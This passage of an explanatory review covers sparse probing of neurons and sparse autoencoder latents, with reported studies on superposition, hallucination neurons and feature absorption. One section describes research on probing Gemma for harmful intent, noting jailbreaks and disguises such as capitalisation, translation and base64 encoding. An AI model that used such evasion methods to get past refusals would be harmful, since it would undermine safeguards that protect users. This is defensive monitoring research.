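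Gurnee and colleagues believed this to be the first demonstration of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They argued that text contains far more phrases and names worth recognising than a model has neurons, and that the early layers have the large input weights and negative biases that toy models use to suppress interference. These arguments are reasonable but indirect, since they did not count more features than neurons. The network also may not use exactly three neurons for the phrase. In their tests on such phrases, the probes' classification loss kept falling for a while as the probes used more neurons, and a network that has to keep interference low may need to separate phrases more widely than a classifier does.

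### Superposition, union or composition

If the best single neuron predicts a label badly and a few neurons together predict it well, the feature may be in superposition, or the label may cover several features or combine them.

Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, such as baseball players and basketball players. A probe that adds up these neurons' activations can recognise athletes in general, even if the network has no single variable for them. The label "athlete" is then a union of narrower features. A union can be detected by checking which neurons fire at the same time. Usually only one of the athlete neurons is active for a given athlete, whereas the three neurons for "social security" are all active at once.

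That check fails when the probed feature is a composition of simpler ones. A network might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. If each outputs 0 or 1, their sum is 3 only when all three properties hold, which is the same arithmetic as in the "social security" example. A probe would do well with k = 3 and badly with k = 1, yet the combination may exist only in the probe. Examining each neuron on other text helps, because a neuron that fires for living people in general has a coherent meaning of its own, unlike one that fires on "social security" and many unrelated phrases.

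The first label that fits a neuron may be wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the athlete neurons' activations over every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything about a particular sport, not just its players. The neuron thought to represent ice hockey seemed to represent Canada instead.

Unions also complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The single-neuron score for "all capitals" would be lower in the larger model, even though its representation is more detailed. Gurnee and colleagues found that representations became sparser on average as models grew, but individual features followed different patterns.

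### Negative examples decide which feature a probe finds

A neuron's score depends on the negative examples used. If the positives are names of politicians, a neuron for politicians, one for political content and one for people will all fire on them. The table shows which of the three would pass as a "politician" neuron with different sets of negatives.

| Negative examples | Politician neuron | Political neuron | Person neuron |
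|---|---|---|---|
| Names of other people | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Random tokens | Passes | Mostly passes | Mostly passes |
| Other people's names and phrases such as "The Democratic Party" | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Random tokens are a weak test because few of them are names or political terms. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem with a neuron that detected the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 score above 0.95. When they counted all its activations instead of a sample, fewer than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

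A hypothetical example shows how misleading a score can be. Suppose a text of a million tokens has 1,000 tokens in paper titles and 1,200 in section titles, and a neuron fires on all of these 2,200 tokens and no others. A researcher builds a dataset from the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 3,000 negatives sampled at random from the rest of the text. About four of the negatives will come from section titles. The neuron's precision is then 1,000/1,004, or 99.6 per cent, on the dataset, but 1,000/2,200, or 45 per cent, on the whole text.

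Carefully chosen negatives, by contrast, can leave out unrelated text that activates the same neurons. The snippets for "social security" ruled out neurons that respond to "social" or "security" alone, but they contained few of the unrelated phrases on which the neurons also fired. A good dataset needs both negatives that closely resemble the labelled feature and a broad sample of other text, though even a broad sample may miss a rare feature.

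Comparing a neuron's precision with its recall hints at why it doesn't match the label. A neuron with high recall and low precision fires on nearly all the positives but also on much else, so its feature may be broader than the label, or it may respond to several unrelated features. All the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature, such as French nouns when the label is French.

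Gurnee and colleagues followed up two such neurons in the largest model. One, which they found by probing for passive verbs, fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. The other, from a probe for verbs in general, responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Neither matches a standard grammatical category. The hint's reliability depends on the dataset, though. The title neuron's precision looked excellent until they counted all its activations.

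### From decoding to use

Neurons that respond to a whole context, such as a language or a type of document, were the best candidates for neurons with a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found a French neuron by averaging activations over passages from the European Parliament. An average can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns, so they also recorded the neuron's activation on each token. They then ablated the neuron by setting its activation to zero everywhere and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

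Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other contexts barely changed. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so other neurons in the large model may carry much of the same information, though the experiment does not show this directly. A neuron can therefore be an excellent detector in both models but affect predictions much more in one than in the other.

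The 8 per cent figure is good evidence that the small model uses the neuron on French text, but it does not establish exactly what the neuron represents. The neuron also fired on French names in text written in other languages, and many neurons for programming languages did not fire on code comments.

By contrast, ablating single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether they were alive, had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model had already computed the fact elsewhere and the neuron merely responded to it, or whether other neurons could make up for the ablated one.

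### Redundant neurons

Sparse probing can also leave out a neuron that the network uses. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation a. A linear probe on both has the score (w₁ + w₂)a, so only the sum of the weights affects its predictions. A probe limited to one neuron (k = 1) can therefore use either one and predict equally well, but the network might use only the other.

Many recent studies use a penalty to select the neurons. L1 regularisation adds a multiple of |w₁| + |w₂| + … to the training loss, which drives most weights to exactly zero. For two identical neurons, this sum is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). If one neuron is slightly noisier in the training sample, the weight tends to go to the other, and a new sample can reverse the choice. L2 regularisation instead adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5,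 0.5), so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

This matters for claims about "hallucination neurons". In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained L1 probes to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was false, using each neuron's contribution to its layer's output. In six models, the probes kept at most 0.35 neurons per thousand. In Mistral-7B they reached 78.4 per cent accuracy on trivia and 75.5 per cent on biomedical questions, compared with 61.7 and 59.4 per cent for the same number of random neurons. The chosen neurons did better in every comparison except Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where they scored 43.1 per cent and the random ones 50.6.

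Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the neurons with positive weights by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply. If so, "hallucination" is too narrow a label for these neurons.

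A replication shows that such a probe can work while only weakly identifying particular neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the detection experiment on two four-billion-parameter models, keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Detection worked, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. In Gemma 3 4B, however, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected.

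Resampling the training data also changed the selection. Average agreement between two selections, measured as the number of neurons they share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both, was between 0.45 and 0.69. For comparison, two sets of ten that share six neurons would score 6/14, or 0.43. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top-ranked neurons of a probe with L2 regularisation. The trivia and biomedical probes shared four neurons out of some 348,000, so the selection was not pure chance, but the biomedical probe shared none with a probe for a third dataset of web questions.

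Their evidence for a causal role is weaker than they suggest. Suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, but suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2. The significance test compared suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random ones. Amplifying the selected neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, as any disturbance might.

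The newer work has therefore changed the checks researchers run more than it has changed what a sparse probe can show. Cavus and colleagues propose that researchers run at least correlation, resampling and random-neuron tests before claiming to have located a behaviour in particular neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) follows an L1 probe with activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input and measures the change in output.

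### A good ranking or a good classifier?

Sparse probing ranks the neurons and then classifies with the best ones, so a high score could come from either step. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the steps by giving each classifier rankings from other methods, as well as random and reversed rankings. They predicted grammatical properties such as gender and tense from a multilingual version of the language model BERT. In roughly half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one classifier using a random or reversed ranking could beat another using the ranking from its own method. Part of one classifier's accuracy came from memorising which words had which labels.

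Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same classifier for all of them. Gurnee and colleagues offered optimal sparse probing as a remedy, because it searches over whole sets of neurons instead of ranking them. For small sets drawn from preselected neurons, this resolves the objection about ranking, but not Antverg and Belinkov's other objection, that the best neurons for a probe may not be the ones the model uses.

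To test whether the model uses the top-ranked coordinates, they shifted those coordinates towards the mean for a different grammatical value. Ranking by mean difference gave only middling probe accuracy, but in most cases shifting the coordinates it selected changed the model's output the most. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates turned 37 per cent of the predicted words into the same word with the wrong gender. Setting those 50 coordinates to zero changed no words in this way, so the result depended heavily on the kind of intervention. The comparison also gives the mean-difference ranking an advantage because, for a property with two values, that ranking selects exactly the coordinates that the intervention shifts furthest.

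### Sparse in which coordinates?

Antverg and Belinkov use "neurons" to mean coordinates of BERT's hidden states, not the outputs of a nonlinear function. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a rotation can spread a feature from one coordinate over all of them without changing the network's behaviour. A dense probe without regularisation would do equally well before and after the rotation, but a 1-sparse probe could go from perfect to useless. Its score in the residual stream therefore depends mostly on the coordinate system.

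Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide evidence that this choice matters in practice. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are", with all other units held at their average activations. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, even though the output is a linear function of the same neurons. They attribute the difference to the privileged basis, which is plausible, but the size comparison alone does not prove it.

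They also tested the instruction-tuned version of the model on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. They chose this neuron for its estimated effect on the model's output, whereas a sparse probe selects neurons by how well they predict a label.

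## Do features from a sparse autoencoder detect concepts better than a direct probe?

The residual stream has no privileged basis, so limiting a probe to a few of the stream's coordinates makes little sense. A sparse autoencoder supplies other coordinates, called latents. If these match the network's own features, each concept that the network represents should have one latent or a few. A probe that reads only those latents has few ways to fit accidental patterns in its training data, so it should generalise better than a dense probe, especially when examples are few, labels are unreliable or the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

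Researchers care about this prediction partly because they cannot check a dictionary against a language model's true features. If the latents made better probes, that would be independent evidence that they are real features of the network.

### Building a probe on latents

The method is the same as for neurons, with latents in their place. The researcher runs the encoder on every training activation, keeps the k latents with the largest mean difference between positive and negative examples, and fits a logistic regression, usually with L1 regularisation, to find the weights v on the latent values z in

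score = v₁z₁ + … + vₖzₖ + b.

The encoder computes the latents from h alone, so they contain no information about the concept that h lacks. When all k latents are active, the score is even linear in h, with weights v₁e₁ + … + vₖeₖ, where eᵢ is the reading direction of latent i. Any advantage has to come from restricting the probe to k ready-made reading directions, each with a ReLU that outputs zero when the feature seems absent, instead of letting it fit thousands of free weights.

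Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that ranking latents by mean difference can mislead because latents differ in scale. Suppose one latent is 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one, while a second is 10 on 40 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives, and 0 otherwise. The second latent ranks higher, with a mean difference of 2 compared with 1, although its AUC is 0.60 and the first latent's is 1. They report that in earlier experiments, rescaling the latents helped when k was below 32 and was unnecessary for larger k.

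### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the prediction in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows from another. For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B at the last token in layer 20. They encoded it with published autoencoders that had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents, and trained probes on the top 16 or top 128 latents.

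Kantamneni and colleagues compared the latent probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. To imitate a practitioner who can choose among several methods, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data for each task and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with the latent probes among the candidates and once without them.

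With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked a latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding another probe to choose from can lower the test AUC because a probe sometimes scores highest on the validation data by luck.

Latents have little room to improve on a dense probe when data are plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, in another experiment, the share of positives from 5 to 95 per cent. The procedure now picked latent probes on as many as 40 tasks, but they brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. In a third experiment, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this also corrupted the validation labels, they compared logistic regression directly with a 128-latent probe, and again the latents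 did not help on average. They replicated their core results on Llama-3.1-8B.

They also tested shifted inputs on eight tasks. They trained the probes on ordinary examples and tested them on 300 altered ones, for instance with the text translated, the spelling or form of names changed, or historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The dense probes generally did better. This is the most direct evidence against the prediction, because latents were supposed to be resistant to such changes, but eight tasks is a small sample. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that evaluations of this kind have mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may underrate latents in practice. Goodfire's objection about labels doesn't account for the noise experiment, but its objection about shift has some merit.

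Latent probes also improved as k grew, and they did better with autoencoders that kept more latents active on each token. We would expect both results if information about many of the labels were spread over a large number of latents.

### What individual latents had learned

One of the eight shifted tasks was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded more strongly to the English phrase than to any of the translations, and it did not fire on the French one.

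They also tested whether transfer was poor because the probes relied on irrelevant latents. They took the eight top-ranked latents for a task, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and dropped the least relevant latents. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task. Both gains were far smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents did not generalise.

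The "living room" latent may still accurately represent something in the network. Gemma could well have a feature for the English phrase, separate from any feature for the room. If so, the dictionary would be right about the network even though the probe would be wrong about French. The training data contained only English, so the label fitted the phrase and the room equally well, and the French test showed that the latent was narrower than the concept the researchers intended.

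Another latent exposed errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and it predicted CoLA's labels with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it fired despite a "grammatical" label did look wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three large language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label for 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than a 128-latent probe did, and both agreed with it much more often than logistic regression did.

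That ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because all three classifiers had about the same overall accuracy against the majority verdict, so one that did better on the disputed quarter must have done worse on the rest. For example, if overall accuracy is 75 per cent, a classifier that is right on 40 per cent of disputed sentences is right on 87 per cent of the others, while one that is right on 20 per cent is right on 93 per cent of the others. A classifier can therefore score higher on disputed labels partly because it learned the labels less well. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that logistic regression could pick out mislabelled sentences in the same way as the latent.

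The third case was distinguishing human-written text from ChatGPT's. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probes used only the last token. The dense probe had learned the same confound. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, punctuation received the highest scores.

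In the last two cases, the researchers found the problem through the latents, and a dense probe later turned out to do the same job. Kantamneni and Engels had been most excited about such case studies in an earlier, more hopeful post, and they described the full paper's results as "substantially more negative".

Latents are convenient because descriptions of them often already exist, but those descriptions can be wrong. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description mentioned only researchers and scientific authors. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that autoencoders are strongest at discovery, even if they are less effective for acting on concepts that people can already name. The punctuation latent fits that view, since nobody had set out to look for full stops.

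### Reading a whole prompt

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion more favourable to autoencoder features in an earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. Their training prompts were synthetic, and they trained their autoencoders on extra biology text. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

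They used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. A latent for a dangerous pathogen then counts even if the pathogen appears only in the first sentence. With max-pooling, latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic test sets, but raw activations did better on the human set. The latents had their largest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On those prompts, the latents had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90.

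This is the reverse of what happened to the "living room" latent. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the Anthropic study covered one subject and trained its dictionary on much more text about that subject. That may have produced latents for biological concepts that work across languages. But the comparison depended on how the researchers pooled the raw activations. They took the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt, as they did for the latents, and that maximum has no clear meaning in the residual stream.

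For example, suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the highest value in each dimension gives (1, 1). If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, the activations become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the highest values are (0.71, 0.71). Rotating that vector back gives (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). The pooled vector has changed, although the network would compute the same thing if its weights were rotated to match. Latents don't have this problem, because a latent's reading direction rotates along with the activations.

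Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets. Probes on the last token's latents had beaten the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of datasets, but probes on max-pooled latents beat the last-token baseline on 19.6 per cent. They then gave the dense probe a better way to read a whole prompt:

score = Σₜ αₜ(v·hₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ).

Here hₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v detects the concept, as in an ordinary probe, and a second learned vector, q, sets each token's weight. Both kinds of probe could now use either the last token or the whole prompt, depending on which did better on validation data. The latents' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that used the whole prompt with one that used a single token.

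### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a task with higher stakes. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, they probed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for harmful intent in the user's request. They labelled a harmful request "harmful" even when it contained a successful jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

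Their training set had 4,046 prompts. Harmful requests came from one benchmark and harmless ones from another, and the researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set, such as a request to put the text in capitals.

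The dense probe was close to perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse. Probes that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suspected that their autoencoders, trained on ordinary text, had missed features specific to conversation, so they trained the autoencoders further on chats. This improved the single-latent probes considerably, but they still did worse than the dense probe.

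The comparison was slightly unfair to the latents because they had helped to clean the dense probe's training data. Early in the project, a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating the two training benchmarks, because only the harmless one contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the latents' help, the dense probe might have generalised less well.

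They thought the network might have no basic concept of harmful intent, so that the dense probe had captured a mixture of many concepts, or that the network might have the concept but the autoencoder had failed to learn it. Either way, they took the result as evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool. Together with other groups' negative results, it led them to give research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

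### Changing the dictionary

If poor autoencoders are to blame, better ones should improve probe performance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that probes did slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels warned that how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness for other tasks.

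*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports a larger effect with a newer design. The paper starts from the fact that a standard encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's reading direction w. This product grows with the activation's length as well as with the cosine between the two, so a long activation raises the scores of latents that hardly match it. Yet most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so the network largely ignores that length.

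The problem becomes serious in autoencoders that keep only the highest scores in a batch of tokens and set the rest to zero. Take reading directions of length 1. A latent with a cosine of 0.2 to an activation of length 10 scores 2, and beats a latent with a cosine of 0.9 to an activation of length 1, which scores 0.9. Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with

‖x‖ᵃ × cos(x, w),

plus constants, where x is the activation after subtraction of a learned offset. With a = 1 this is the ordinary score, and with a = 0 it ignores length. Training settled on a value of about 0.26, at which the two scores in the example become 0.36 and 0.9.

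They tested this on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the accuracy of the best single latent rose from 0.667 to 0.808, or to 0.813 when each latent had its own exponent. The two kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the activations equally well. The gain was only 3.4 percentage points on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, and on sentiment the ordinary autoencoder did better by 3.5 points.

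Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the gain to features that the ordinary dictionary never learned. When they restricted both dictionaries to the latents they had in common, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 2. But when they switched only the scoring rule of a trained dictionary and kept its weights, the probing accuracy moved to match the new rule. Some useful directions must therefore have been present in the ordinary dictionary, where latents that respond to length crowded them out. Under either explanation, the score of the best latent changed by 14 points while the network and labels stayed the same, so a low score for one dictionary is weak evidence about what the network represents. These experiments compare two kinds of dictionary, so they don't establish that the better one would beat a dense probe.

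In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. Their autoencoder turned a 256-number summary of each event into 1,024 latents and reconstructed the summary almost perfectly, accounting for 99.4 per cent of the variance. A linear probe on the summary predicted the size of the network's error with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed their tests for that property.

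To pass those tests, a latent also had to keep its accuracy on events matched for brightness and other possible confounds, so its score is not fully comparable with the probe's AUC. But the result is unsurprising. The size of an error can depend on many aspects of an event, including its brightness and noise. A probe trained on the errors learns to combine these into a single variable that predicts the error, but estimating direction doesn't obviously require the network to do so.

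### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

A simple calculation shows how well a sum of weak features can separate two classes. Suppose the network has no feature for a label, but 25 of its features each correlate weakly with the label. Within each class, these features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each feature's mean differs by 0.5 between the classes. A sum of k of them separates the classes by 0.5√k standard deviations, which gives an AUC of Φ(0.5√k/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

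| Features in the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.96 |

Even with a perfect dictionary, which has one latent for each of these features, a probe on k latents would do much worse than a dense probe when k is small. The dense probe's direction would be a sum of 25 reading directions, none of which is a feature for the label.

Suppose instead that the network does have a single feature for the label, with an AUC of 0.96, and that a poor dictionary has split it into 25 noisy latents. If the noise cancels when a probe adds the latents together, every row of the table would be the same. A researcher could not tell from the accuracies alone whether the feature was missing from the network or only from the dictionary.

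Sparse autoencoders can miss features that are present in the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on synthetic data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The features an autoencoder learns can also change from one training run to the next, and one latent can take over cases that another should detect.

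High accuracy on an autoencoder's latents is no easier to interpret than high accuracy on raw activations, because a classifier can succeed on the latents even if the autoencoder has not isolated the concept. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the raw activations. They did not investigate why, but suggested that the penalty on latent values shrinks them and so leaves a trace of every feature in the residual.

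The comparison is also unfair to latents because it tests only one layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for all 113 tasks because the dense baselines did best there. A network might represent a concept with one or two features at another layer but spread it across many at layer 20. A dense probe could still combine those signals, but a probe on a few latents couldn't. A fairer test would use validation data to choose a layer for each method. We don't know how much this would change the averages, but it can matter for a particular concept. In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a latent for depth in the detector with an AUC of 0.986 in layer 2, but no valid one in the last layer.

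The labels favour a dense probe because they follow a human definition. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post imagined a network whose own concept is very close, but not identical, to harmful intent. A latent that captured the network's concept exactly would disagree with some of the benchmark's labels, while a probe trained on those labels could learn to match them. The latent would still be the better guide to how the network behaves. The commenter suggested having probes predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a benchmark's labels.

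Probes might not improve much even if an autoencoder found the network's true features. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probes on a "true" basis might be only slightly better than ordinary ones, and propose testing this on models of board games, where researchers know the features. Marks, replying to Smith and colleagues, expected sparse probes to generalise no better than dense ones, or only slightly better, even if the latents decomposed the activations perfectly. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a small gap between sparse and dense probes would not have troubled him, but that a large one suggests the autoencoder has failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept of the network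 or because the autoencoder is bad.

Marks's interpretation of the accuracies is more convincing, since the calculation above produces a large gap even with a perfect dictionary. He thinks a fair test would be a different experiment, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. This would use the one advantage latents have over a dense probe, which is that people can inspect them separately. The pruning of the "living room" probe was a small trial of this idea, with a language model as the judge, but it could not make an English latent respond to French.

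## Are sparse autoencoder features the network's own features?

Accuracy cannot show whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are the network's own features, but the question also matters for judging probes. Anyone who says that a probe misses the network's features assumes that some other method finds them, and the main candidate is the sparse autoencoder. If its latents are partly artefacts of how it was trained, then when a probe and a latent disagree, the error may lie in the latent.

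### A latent that skips "short"

Spelling makes a good test because a word's first letter is unambiguous. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on the residual stream at the new word's token. They then used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and chose for each letter the latent whose reading direction was most similar to the probe.

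No autoencoder matched the probes' F1 scores. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparsest autoencoders, which activate few latents per token, and low precision and high recall in the least sparse ones.

A latent can harmlessly miss part of a category when another latent covers the rest, which is called feature splitting. In one dictionary, one latent fired on words beginning with a capital L and another on words beginning with a lowercase l, and a probe that uses both recovers the whole category. The misses for S were odder. Latent 6510 in a layer-3 dictionary looked like a plain "starts with S" detector, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

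The writing direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction to the activation. Chanin and colleagues measured how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded the average score for the other letters. On "short", ablating latent 1085 reduced this gap far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, it no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that the part of the latent the model used for spelling lay along the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the latent for the specific word has absorbed the general feature.

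### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

Absorption comes from the training objective. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by the direction d₁ and the word "short" by the direction d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. "Short" starts with S, so it produces the activation d₁ + d₂. Another S word, such as "sand", produces d₁ plus a direction of its own, which we can ignore.

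The natural dictionary reads and writes the two features along d₁ and d₂. An absorbing dictionary uses different vectors:

| | Reading direction | Writing direction | Value on "sand" | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | d₁ − d₂ | d₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | d₂ | d₁ + d₂ | 0 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. The standard penalty is the sum of the latents' values, so on "short" it is 2 for the natural dictionary and 1 for the absorbing one. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs have both features and 20 per cent have only "starts with S". The average penalty is then 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 for the natural dictionary and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 for the absorbing one. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to full, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs.

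In the proof, the second writing direction can be longer than 1, which many autoencoders forbid. The argument still holds if its length must be 1, because latent 2 then has to take the value √2 on "short", and √2 (about 1.41) is still less than 2.

They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution. Less regular data led to partial absorption. After they made the strength of the general feature vary a little, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were present at full strength, and not at all when the general feature was at 0.75. If the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general feature's latent still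 dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more frequent in wider and sparser autoencoders. Some of the autoencoders tested were TopK autoencoders, which don't penalize latent values but allow only a fixed number of latents to be active. Absorption still helps these autoencoders because it frees a place for another latent.

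Training a probe does not encourage absorption. In logistic regression, every S word the probe misclassifies adds to the loss, including "short", and leaving a word to another unit does not reduce it. For first letters, the probe therefore seems to be the better guide to what the network represents. The evidence for this is narrower than the absorption rates suggest, though. Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption only if the probe classifies the word correctly and the absorbing latent overlaps with the probe direction, so the rates use the probe as the standard and do not test it. The ablation of latent 1085 does test it, but only for one word in one layer.

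The general latent still has some use after absorption. In the table, latent 1 writes along d₁, which is exactly the feature direction, and only its reading direction is wrong. A researcher could add d₁ to an activation to strengthen "starts with S", but could not rely on latent 1 to detect when the feature is present.

### Do atomic features exist?

Feature absorption may happen because the dictionary is too small or too sparse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of which features a dictionary should find.

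Peng and colleagues start from the additive model h = Σ fᵢdᵢ. They assume that at most K features are active on any input, and that the directions are spread out enough that two different combinations of K features never give nearly the same activation. The features in such a description are called atoms. If every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied values, any other exact dictionary with the same number of entries and the same K is the same dictionary in a different order. No exact dictionary can use fewer than K features per input, and one with fewer entries than there are atoms needs at least 2K features for some inputs. "The network's own features" is therefore well defined if the additive model holds exactly, but they say that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist.

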